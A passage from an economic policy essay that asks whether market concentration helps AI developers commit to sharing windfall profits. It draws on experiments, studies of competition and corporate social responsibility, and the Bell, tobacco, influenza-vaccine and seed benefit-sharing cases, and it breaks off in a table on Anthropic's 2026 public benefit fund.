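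Sellers in the Swiss market could recover some of their extra cost by charging a higher price. A developer that shares its profit could do the same only if customers would pay more for a model because the profit is shared. That may be harder, since the choice of model doesn't visibly hurt a particular person, and many customers are businesses with their own costs to control. Avoiding harm is also different from giving a stranger part of a windfall, which people may regard as generous but not required.

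### From students to companies

Companies might accept partial agreements more readily than students do. In the experiments by Kosfeld and colleagues, a student earned about €24 in two hours, and so had little to lose by rejecting an unfair deal. A chief executive would have to explain to shareholders why the company gave up billions of dollars because a rival was free riding. If that pressure makes developers behave more as the theory assumes, three of them might sign while a fourth stayed out, but the fourth would also have less reason to fear that the others would abandon the agreement.

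However, organizations do sometimes object to free riders. Kosfeld and colleagues point to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States declined to ratify. In 2006, a Dutch government advisory council advised against following the treaty's targets too strictly, partly because large countries had not joined.

The players in the commitment experiments also had equal resources, so the results don't test Olson's prediction that one large member may pay for a common good alone, or show what a developer far ahead of its rivals in capability would do. The AI race experiment described earlier let one player get ahead, but it had only two players, and they couldn't share the prize.

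Commitments were also much easier to enforce in the laboratory. Once the volunteers agreed, their points went into the fund automatically, and the commitment ended with the round. A developer would sign years before it owed anything and could look for a way out in the meantime. The success rates of 39 to 61 percent in groups of four therefore measure how often people agree to a commitment, not how often they would keep one that became expensive.

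## Do firms in concentrated industries give more or less?

Students in a laboratory have no shareholders and no brand to protect, so economists have also studied how real companies behave. One hypothesis is that market power makes companies more generous, because they have profit to spare and no rival can undercut them. The economist Milton Friedman regarded corporate social spending as a cost to shareholders, and on that view tougher competition leaves less money for it. The opposing hypothesis is that companies do good works to stand out, so they do more when customers and staff can easily leave.

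Concentration could increase or decrease giving, depending on the level of competition. Suppose that a social program costs a company 3 and attracts 4 customers from its rivals. If each customer brings in a profit of 1, the program is worthwhile. A monopolist would gain nothing, because it already has those customers. But if so many rivals enter that each customer brings in only 0.5, the program returns only 2, less than its cost, and the company drops it.

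Good works are only a rough proxy for a benefit-sharing commitment. Most studies use ratings that count things like childcare for staff, safe products and charitable programs. A company can drop any of these next year, and none obliges it to hand over part of a windfall.

The ratings also don't measure how much money the public receives. In the earlier market where the price is 100 minus total output, a monopolist earns 2,500 and four competing firms earn a combined 1,600. The four would have to give away a share of their profit 56 percent larger than the monopolist's share to give as much as the monopolist.

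### Social ratings and competition

Fernández-Kranz and Santalo (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, found that companies in less concentrated industries had better social ratings and polluted less. Ratings also improved when imports took more of the market. An earlier version by Fernandez and Santaló (2008) estimated that doubling competition would raise an average company's rating by 184 to 800 percent. That range is too wide to be very useful, and it isn't in the published paper's abstract.

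Ratings also varied more between companies in the same industry when competition was stronger. This fits the idea that some companies use good works to stand out while others don't bother. In AI, competition might therefore lead one or two companies to sign eagerly a commitment to share their gains, rather than produce a general agreement.

But a correlation can't show that competition caused the higher ratings. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, points out that chief executives who think long term may favor both good works and industries with less competition. Companies might also use good works to keep foreign rivals out, in which case social spending would affect competition rather than the reverse.

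Flammer avoided this problem by studying 34 large cuts in US import tariffs in the 1990s, which made it easier for foreign companies to compete. On average, the cuts halved the tariff, from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. Flammer matched each of 254 affected manufacturers with a similar company whose tariff had not fallen sharply, then compared how the two companies' ratings changed from the three years before the cut to the three years after.

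The affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more "strengths", the good practices that the rating agency counts. They had started with an average of 1.75, so this was an increase of 18 to 23 percent. The extra strengths mostly benefited people with whom the companies did business:

| Main beneficiaries | Extra strengths after a tariff cut |
|---|---|
| Employees | 0.17 |
| Customers | 0.13 |
| The environment | 0.06 |
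| Society at large | 0.00 |

The bottom row matters most for benefit sharing. Companies under pressure did more for staff and customers, who could leave, but showed no measurable increase in what they did for society at large. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so a small effect is possible. A developer facing more competition might similarly offer its staff better terms and its customers safer products without promising the public anything.

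The tariff cuts may not have been random, since politicians could have chosen industries that were already changing. But Flammer found similar results using only cuts made under large international agreements, which are harder for one industry to influence. Managers also seem to have noticed the cuts, even though a cut of 1.3 percentage points is small. Among companies with searchable reports, those affected by the cuts became 38 percent more likely to discuss growing competition, compared with 7 percent for the matched companies.

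This is good evidence that easier entry increases some kinds of social spending, but weaker competition may not reduce it. The period had only two large tariff increases, too few for Flammer to test this. The new competition also came from abroad, and Flammer argues that American companies had an advantage in their relationships with local customers and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such advantage over each other, though they might have one over the Chinese makers of open-weight models.

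The increase was more than twice as large among companies that sold to consumers as among those that sold to businesses, although Flammer warns that other differences between the two groups could explain this. If goodwill matters less to business customers, developers that sell mainly to businesses would gain less by sharing.

*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* used data on competition laws in 48 countries from 2002 to 2015 and also found that companies increased their social responsibility efforts when competition intensified, especially where social norms favored such efforts. Again, they seem to have done so to strengthen their relationships with workers, suppliers and customers.

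A newer tariff study, summarized for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, found that companies facing stronger competition cut emissions from their own production by 20 to 25 percent relative to revenue. But using less energy also saves a company money, so the finding is weak evidence of whether it would give money away.

Few studies examine corporate giving alone, and reviewers disagree about what one of the best known found. Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018), in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, report that a 2006 paper by Fisman, Heal and Nair found no statistically significant link between competition and corporate philanthropy. Flammer lists the same paper among those that found a positive link between competition and social responsibility. If Duanmu and colleagues are right, the 2006 finding is consistent with Flammer's own results, which show no effect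 for society at large.

### When competition has the opposite effect

Duanmu and colleagues found some evidence that competition made Chinese manufacturers worse for the environment. When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, foreign competition increased more in industries with high tariffs than in those with low tariffs. The researchers compared companies in Jiangsu province using official pollution ratings from 2000 to 2005. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition lowered a company's rating by about 16 percent. This effect appeared only after they allowed for separate trends in each city, and even then it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

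The decline was worse among companies that competed by keeping costs low than among those that tried to make their products distinctive. Duanmu and colleagues argue that most Chinese customers at the time cared about price, so a cleaner factory didn't win a company much business.

The Chinese companies also started in much less concentrated markets. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Chinese manufacturing industries averaged 188, while the industries of Flammer's affected companies averaged about 3,160 before the tariff cuts. A market split equally among three firms would score 3,333. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and Flammer's overstates concentration because it leaves out imports. Still, the AI industry looks more like Flammer's sample, in which more competition increased good works.

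Zhu and Wang (2025), in *New Firm entry and ESG performance*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2022, using ratings of their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Moderate entry by new firms raised existing companies' ratings, but heavy entry lowered them by straining those companies' resources. Most of the effect was on the social part of the ratings, especially employees' pay. If AI developers behave similarly, a few more serious competitors would encourage them to share their gains, but many cheap models that wiped out their profit margins would discourage it.

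The capability gap may also affect how much a developer shares. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Fading virtue, flourishing profits*, found that when companies' competitors had trouble raising money, the companies moved resources from social spending to their main business. The cuts made them more profitable and increased their market power. A developer whose rivals ran short of capital might likewise put extending its lead ahead of sharing. This evidence concerns companies with a chance to widen their lead, so a developer whose dominance was already secure might behave differently.

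A competitive lead could also change what a company gives. Duanmu and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Kaul and Luo in which companies with a weak competitive advantage tend to give money to nonprofits, while those with a strong one tend to run social programs themselves. By that reasoning, a leading AI developer would rather offer free access to its models than pay an independent distributor. Offering access would also let it keep more control over what it gave.

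Competition might have a stronger effect when there are few firms, because each one draws more attention. In *Does product market competition promote or reduce firms' corporate social responsibility behavior?*, Wang and Marquis studied 1,677 privately controlled Chinese companies from 2008 to 2017. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Marquis works, competition encouraged good works more among companies that received more attention from the media and investors. Attention from the central government also strengthened the effect, but attention from local governments weakened it. Public attention may therefore encourage sharing among a few AI developers that compete hard, but have less effect on a monopolist.

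### Responsible Care

These studies cover companies acting separately. The American chemical industry offers evidence on what happens when many companies make the same promise and nobody punishes those that break it.

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair the damage alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

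The codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't say how much pollution a company had to cut. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox blame the weak enforcement partly on antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

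The study used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical, the size of the plant and its type of business. Large companies were more likely to belong, as Olson's theory would predict. Companies with well-known names were also more likely to belong, but so were those that polluted more than others in the same business.

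Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so there was little data for that test. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start. The safest conclusion is that the program did not speed up members' progress.

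The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after the program began. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to companies outside it, in which case joining protected a company from pressure to improve.

Later research was even less favorable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join the program. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

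In 2005 the program began to require inspections by independent certifiers. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found that the requirement made no significant difference. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the result is a reason not to assume that an audit alone would make AI developers keep a pledge.

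King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also report badly run plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it did twice. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The small number of companies may have helped, but with only one example we can't separate its effect from that of the threat of closure. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective programs rely on impartial checks and pressure from outside groups or governments.

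### AI companies' safety promises

AI developers are fewer and more closely watched than chemical companies, but their voluntary promises have also had a mixed record. In 2023, leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct against those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

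The commitments were often vague, and the White House had no system to monitor them. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little, or only that it disclosed little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple fits the idea that companies under the closest scrutiny do more, but a company whose main business is AI also has more reason to publish its safety work.

By July 2026, some leading companies were quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols, according to an outside review reported in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). In the same week, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published an index in which seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, wrote that the index showed companies reversing bans on military use and changing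 their positions on "red lines", things they had said they would not do. Anthropic scored highest, but AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

These companies revised promises that carried no penalty, even though they were few and well known. It is unknown whether a larger group would have done worse, because the reviews had no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members.

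Safety promises also differ from profit pledges in when they are tested. As in the race models, a developer has a reason to weaken a safety promise as soon as the race gets closer, but a profit pledge may not face a real test for many years.

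## When have concentrated industries accepted binding sharing?

Chemical companies and AI developers could weaken their promises because nobody punished them for it. A few other industries have taken on obligations they couldn't drop as easily, usually in exchange for something they badly wanted.

### The Bell System, 1956

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued Bell for shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market, and asked the court to separate Western Electric from Bell. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. In return for keeping Western Electric, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones, and stay out of most unregulated businesses.

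Bell shared technology instead of money. Once other companies had the right to use a patent, Bell couldn't revoke that right if the patent later became valuable.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents owned by others. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working-paper version put the overall increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

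The lack of any effect in telecommunications probably has to do with Western Electric, the subsidiary from which Bell kept buying its equipment. A newcomer with free patents still had few customers. The newcomers' lack of customers also made the deal cheaper for Bell. Suppose a patent earns 5 in royalties from other industries and protects a profit of 100 in telephones. Licensing it for free costs Bell only 5 if newcomers can't sell telephone equipment anyway, but could cost as much as 105 if they can.

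A dominant AI developer might similarly be willing to give away technology for use in markets it doesn't plan to enter. The public could gain a lot from that, as it did from Bell's patents, while the developer's main market stayed closed to competitors.

Bell had no rival that could gain by refusing to sign, so free riding was not a problem. The threat of losing Western Electric seems to explain the deal better than Bell's size does, although the government would almost certainly not have sued a small company for monopolizing the market.

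### Tobacco, 1998

Four companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) sold about 98 percent of American cigarettes in 1997, according to *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998). The industry's score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 3,360, nearly the same as that of a market split equally among three firms.

Having so few firms didn't guarantee cooperation, even on prices. In the early 1990s Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds tried to raise the price of cheap cigarettes, but Brown & Williamson and a smaller company, Liggett, didn't go along as fully as they wanted. In April 1993 Philip Morris responded by cutting the price of Marlboros by 40 cents a pack.

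The companies came together because many state governments sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the largest companies agreed with most state attorneys general on a national deal, but it needed approval from Congress. Antismoking groups, which had stayed out of the talks, lobbied for a tougher Senate bill, and the bill lost the legal protections that the companies wanted. The companies ran television advertisements against it, and it failed in June 1998.

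A narrower settlement followed that November. The four companies promised 46 states yearly payments with no end date and accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters such as Joe Camel. The states gave up their past and future claims over treatment costs, but smokers could still sue. The other four states (Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas) had already settled separately.

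R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024) reproduces the text. The first payment was $2.4 billion, which the companies split according to their stock market value. Bulow and Klemperer had criticized that method in the earlier deal because it charged each company according to its means and not the harm it had done. The annual payments began in 2000 with a base amount of $4.5 billion, which rose in steps to $9 billion from 2018. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the formula is:

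a company's payment = its share of the four companies' sales × base amount × adjustments for inflation and total sales

With a base of $9 billion and no inflation, a company with half of the four companies' sales owes $4.5 billion. If all four sell a tenth fewer cigarettes than in 1997, that company owes about $4.05 billion. The payment therefore works much like a tax on each pack, which Bulow and Klemperer expected to settle at about 35 cents.

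### Who paid for the tobacco settlement?

A charge on every pack of cigarettes raises all the companies' costs together, so each can raise its price without losing customers to the others. Bulow and Klemperer report that the companies all raised their national prices after the Florida and Mississippi settlements, and again after those in Texas and Minnesota.

Their figures for 1997 allow a rough estimate of who paid. Americans bought about 24 billion packs at an average price of $1.90, and the companies made an operating profit of 33 cents on each. Economists commonly estimated that a 10 percent price increase would cut sales by 4 percent. If the companies added the whole 35 cents to the price, it would rise by 18 percent and sales would fall by about 7 percent. Then:

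the states receive: 22.1 billion packs × $0.35 = about $7.7 billion a year

the companies lose: 1.8 billion packs × $0.33 = about $0.6 billion a year

On this estimate, the companies lose about 8 cents for every dollar that smokers pay and the states receive. Bulow and Klemperer gave a similar ratio for the failed 1997 deal, which would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in profit and brought governments about $13 billion. Snyder (2007) reported an estimate that the 1998 settlement had reduced smoking by only 4 percent, which would make the companies' loss even smaller.

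Raising the same $7.7 billion through a pledge of profits would have taken nearly all of the industry's 1997 operating profit of $7.9 billion. Companies also can't pass the cost of such a pledge on to customers as easily as a charge per pack, because giving away a fixed share of profit doesn't change which price is most profitable.

The leading AI developers might therefore accept a fee on each unit of AI use more readily than a Windfall Clause that raised the same amount, but their customers would pay most of the fee. Bulow and Klemperer described the 1997 deal as a way for the tobacco companies to collude on higher prices, and were just as critical of the 1998 settlement. Concentration made this kind of sharing easier, mainly because it let the companies fund the payments by charging their customers more.

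### Stopping other companies from undercutting the signers

Signers can pass on a charge only if customers can't easily switch to a company that doesn't pay it. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that, with the earlier state settlements included, a cigarette company outside the deal would have a 40-cent advantage on a pack that cost about 20 cents to make.

The settlement gave small companies a reason to join by exempting those that signed from payments on sales up to 125 percent of their 1997 level. Small companies had sold only about 1.4 percent of cigarettes in 1997, so the exemption covered less than 2 percent of the market. If they had sold 40 percent, it would have covered half the market, and the payments would have been far smaller.

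Liggett, which had 1.3 percent of the market, got even better terms. It claimed that its earlier settlement with the states exempted it from any penalty for staying out, and a court ruling in its favor would have badly damaged the deal. Philip Morris agreed to pay Liggett $150 million to sign and another $150 million for three brands that were probably worth about half that. As in the holdout problem from assurance contracts, Liggett extracted more than its total stock market value, which had been around $100 million before the settlement talks.

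State governments penalized companies that didn't sign the settlement. Under its model law, these companies had to put roughly as much per cigarette into an escrow account as signers paid. The money stays there for 25 years as security against a lawsuit, and the company gets back whatever the state hasn't won in court or through a settlement. Because the deposits weren't tax-deductible, Bulow and Klemperer estimated that a company would need to raise its price by 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit, leaving it 20 cents worse off than a signer.

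The settlement also gave the states a strong reason to enforce these laws. The signers pay less if they lose more than two percentage points of market share compared with 1997, and if independent economists find that the settlement was a significant cause:

percentage cut in payments = 3 × (signers' 1997 share − 2 − their share now)

If their share falls from 99 to 92 percent, the cut is 3 × (99 − 2 − 92) = 15 percent, or $1.35 billion on a payment of $9 billion. A more complex formula applies once the cut passes 50 percent.

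This may have been too generous. Bulow and Klemperer noted that a signer could receive 40 cents for each pack it lost to non-signers, while R.J. Reynolds earned only about 25 cents on each pack it sold and Brown & Williamson about 20 cents.

A state escapes the cut if it enforced its escrow law diligently, and the other states then cover its share. Suppose states owed nine-tenths of the $9 billion prove they were diligent. The other states are owed $900 million, less than the $1.35 billion cut, so they receive nothing that year.

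Every state in the settlement passed the law, but the Arbitration Panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023) describes how companies got around it. A company could reclaim all of its deposit except a fraction equal to the state's share of the national settlement. A company that sold only in a state with a 2 percent share could deposit $1 million and get back about $980,000. By 2005, most states had closed this loophole and begun to ban brands whose makers didn't comply. Other companies sold cigarettes in a state for up to 15 months before a deposit was due, then moved to another state.

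Non-signers' market share kept growing despite these laws and triggered the cut for several years. In 2023, three retired judges were still deciding whether some states had enforced their laws properly between 2005 and 2007. More than fifty other companies have joined the settlement since 1998, but some stopped paying, and states had to pursue several through bankruptcy courts.

Even so, the main obligation has lasted. The payments continued after mergers reduced the original four companies to two, and South Carolina received $63 million in April 2026, according to *Attorney General Alan Wilson announces state receives more than $63 million* (South Carolina Attorney General, 2026).

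The settlement did less to control how the states used the money. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025* puts New York's total since 1998 at about $20.6 billion, including $583 million in 2025. The state spent $39 million of its own funds on tobacco prevention that fiscal year.

In AI, the makers of open-weight models would be in the position of the small cigarette companies. They would be harder to control, because a state can require a tax stamp on every pack of cigarettes but not on a model that people download and run themselves. A government could instead charge the data centers that run the models, though the charge wouldn't reach data centers abroad.

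### Influenza vaccines, 2011

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses and prepare them for use in vaccines. Around 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the network, because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which lets companies use the samples if they share some of the benefits.

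A fairly small group of manufacturers makes most of the world's influenza vaccine. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* counts more than 100 contracts under the framework, which cover antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines.

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* sets out two main obligations for the companies. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network pay a yearly contribution, and those that sign supply contracts must provide WHO with a set percentage of their products as they make them during the next influenza pandemic. The contributions total $28 million a year, according to Infection Control Today. About 70 percent helps countries prepare, and the rest goes into a reserve for a pandemic. By 2026, WHO had collected $350 million and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production.

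In return, the manufacturers get viruses and data they need for their products. The contracts are legally binding, but the most important promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. When one comes, rich countries will probably offer high prices for early doses, and a manufacturer's home government may block exports. Companies do make their yearly payments, but these are cheap, so they are weaker evidence that companies would keep a more expensive promise.

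A company that refuses to sign can't get samples from the network, but it might get them from another recipient. In 2019 WHO's members amended the framework to require some of these indirect users to sign a contract too (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, 2022). Like the tobacco escrow laws, the framework had to be changed once companies could get the benefit another way.

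In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, Huvos calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. She has reason to praise it because she heads its secretariat, but the slow progress of its proposed successor suggests that such systems are hard to build.

That successor is part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, according to WHO. The agreement still lacks an annex on sharing pathogens and the products companies make from them. In May 2026, member states gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data, how to treat genetic sequences, and when a company's obligations should begin.

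Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or set only minimum terms and let WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. Standard contracts would give a large manufacturer less chance to bargain for special treatment, as Liggett did. More than 80 countries had proposed drafts of such contracts by December 2025.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that a round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, although delegates thought their positions were getting closer. They hadn't settled whether the annex should exclude influenza. In November, the countries again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

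Genetic sequences are a particular problem because researchers can begin work on some vaccines from a sequence alone. A country can refuse to ship a virus, but anyone can copy the virus's sequence once it is in an open database.

### Seeds and genetic data

The international plant treaty of 2001 was an attempt at a similar exchange for crops. It covers 35 food crops and 29 forage plants, and gives breeders access to samples under standard contracts. A company that sells a new variety bred from a sample must pay part of its sales into a benefit-sharing fund only if it prevents others from using the variety for further research and breeding, for example with a patent.

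The seed industry is quite concentrated. Four companies (Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF) sell roughly half of the world's commercial seed, though that is much less than the tobacco companies' 98 percent. If few firms and large profits were enough, the fund should have done reasonably well.

Devex's *Can nations hammer out a deal to preserve crop diversity* reports that only six seed companies had paid anything into the fund, and that their payments totaled $824,680, or 2.2 percent of its income. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions. Breeders and researchers have exchanged 6.7 million samples, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Food on the Negotiation Table*, so the companies' payments amount to about 12 cents per sample.

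Part of the explanation is that a new variety can take many years to reach the market. A company can also avoid payment by using its own seed collections or by leaving its new varieties open to other breeders, which is a form of sharing too, though it brings the fund no money. Manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network pay for access every year, whereas a seed company gets its sample first and pays only if a product later meets certain conditions.

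Some countries wanted to replace this system with subscriptions. The seed industry says it will pay if the terms are fair, practical and legally clear, according to Seed World. The industry had earlier made a declaration on paying, but withdrew it after talks stalled in 2019 over payment rates and genetic sequence data. In Lima in November 2025, after twelve years of talks, negotiators again failed to reach agreement (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025*, 2025). Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* reported that the decision would wait at least two more years.

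The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, depends even more on goodwill. It asks companies that profit from genetic sequence data to pay 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. These companies include drug and cosmetics makers, biotechnology companies, and plant and animal breeders. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year.

By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of one year's hoped-for income. The money came from three small contributors:

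| Company | Paid to the Cali Fund |
|---|---|
| Prozomix (UK) | $5,000 |
| E-BIOM (Belgium) | $1,085 |
| TierraViva AI (UK) | $1,000 |

Two other companies had pledged another $3,571. Juliette Landry of the research institute IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company might well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. The fund invites governments to encourage payment through their laws, but an adviser at another organization said no country had or was even discussing such a law. Anyone can use the data in the public databases without paying, so a company gives up nothing by refusing.

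Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, and assurance that a payment will count in countries that have their own rules, so that they don't pay twice. The drug industry's international federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation had also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

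The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* shows that the president's draft decision at the biodiversity conference in Armenia that October kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the system further. Although the fund had been open for 20 months, the draft also included a request for views from governments and others on the basic question of what counts as "direct and indirect use" of the data.

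### Was it concentration?

Companies agreed to meaningful obligations where refusing would have cost them something:

| Case | Industry | Cost of refusing | Treatment of outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | One dominant firm | Possible breakup | None needed | Free patents |
| Tobacco | Four firms with 98% of sales | State lawsuits | Exemptions for joiners, escrow for others | Billions of dollars a year |
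| Influenza | Fairly few vaccine makers | No virus samples | No samples, and contracts for some indirect users | $350 million, and a claim on about 11% of pandemic vaccine |
| Seeds | Four firms with about half of sales | Little | Little | $824,680 |
| Cali Fund | Many industries | Nothing | None | $7,085 |

Five cases are too few to separate all these influences, but some of them allow a comparison within one industry. In June 1998 the big tobacco companies defeated a bill that would have made them pay, and in November they signed a settlement that did. The number of firms, their market shares and the barriers to entry had barely changed, but the terms were different. The bill would have charged $1.10 a pack without giving the companies the legal protection they wanted, while the settlement charged about 35 cents and ended the states' lawsuits.

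Manufacturers of influenza products pay WHO every year for access to its laboratories, but no large drug company had paid the Cali Fund anything by October 2026. Payments to the Cali Fund would be larger, which may explain some of the difference. But a manufacturer that doesn't sign with WHO loses access to virus samples, while a company that doesn't pay the Cali Fund can keep using the same free databases.

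Bargaining power therefore seems to have mattered more than concentration. In the bargaining model, this power is the loss a company expects if it refuses to share, and concentration raises the payment only if it raises that loss. Concentration may have raised the expected loss for Bell, whose dominance was the reason for the lawsuit. It did little to raise it for the seed companies under the plant treaty, because nobody could cut them off from genetic material they already had.

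Concentration made the tobacco deal easier to carry out. The states could collect from four companies, which could pass the cost on to customers, and the companies outside the deal were small enough to buy off or penalize. New companies also had trouble entering the market, because the US had banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, smokers were loyal to their brands, and newcomers feared being sued. Even so, the growth of companies outside the deal caused decades of legal disputes, and open-weight AI models can spread much faster than a new brand of cigarettes.

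The successful deals also cost the companies fairly little compared with what they had at stake. Bell gave away patents largely for use in industries it couldn't enter, and influenza manufacturers together pay $28 million a year. By the estimate above, the tobacco companies gave up about 7 percent of their profit, somewhat less than the 9.8 percent in the Windfall Clause's worked example. They did so only after dozens of states had sued them.

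## What have the leading AI developers committed to so far?

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers started offering to share their wealth before any law or court required them to, in 2026. However, one bill in Congress would have taken far more than they offered.

### Proposals from April to July

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. It could pay its returns directly to people, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI did not promise any of its own shares.

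On June 1, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the stock of AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). His bill would require the companies to hand over the stock only once. President Trump also discussed public stakes in AI companies that month, though Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about giving one. By July, OpenAI was reportedly offering about 5 percent of its stock, under a plan in which other leading developers would give similar stakes. Altman discussed sharing equity with lawmakers from both parties.

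The two plans differ greatly in size. OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion in June and Anthropic $965 billion. A 5 percent stake in both would have been worth about $91 billion, or $267 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4 percent of its value a year would have paid each of them about $11 annually. A 50 percent stake would have paid ten times as much.

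A compulsory transfer would face legal challenges that a voluntary one would avoid. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Supporters could call the transfer a tax, which needs no compensation. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population unless it is a tax on income, and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on property as direct. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court declined to decide whether Congress can tax a gain the owner hasn't yet received. Congress might have more success with a tax on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, a kind of tax the Court upheld in 1911.

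These doubts reduce what a developer would give up to stop the bill. Suppose the developer's owners think the bill has a 20 percent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50 percent chance of surviving in court. They expect to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 percent = 5 percent of the company, about what OpenAI was reportedly offering. If they were sure the courts would uphold the law, they would give up as much as 10 percent.

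### Anthropic's fund

On October 18, Anthropic announced its own fund without waiting for its rivals. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

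At the May valuation of $965 billion, 5 percent of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion. The company went public in November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that valuation, the same stake would be worth about $88 billion.

How large the stake can become depends on the baseline, which Anthropic hadn't disclosed when it announced the fund, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. It also depends on what "every 50% increase" means. Each step could be 50 percent above the previous one, or it could be half the original baseline:

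| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Largest stake if each step is 50% above the last | Largest stake if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
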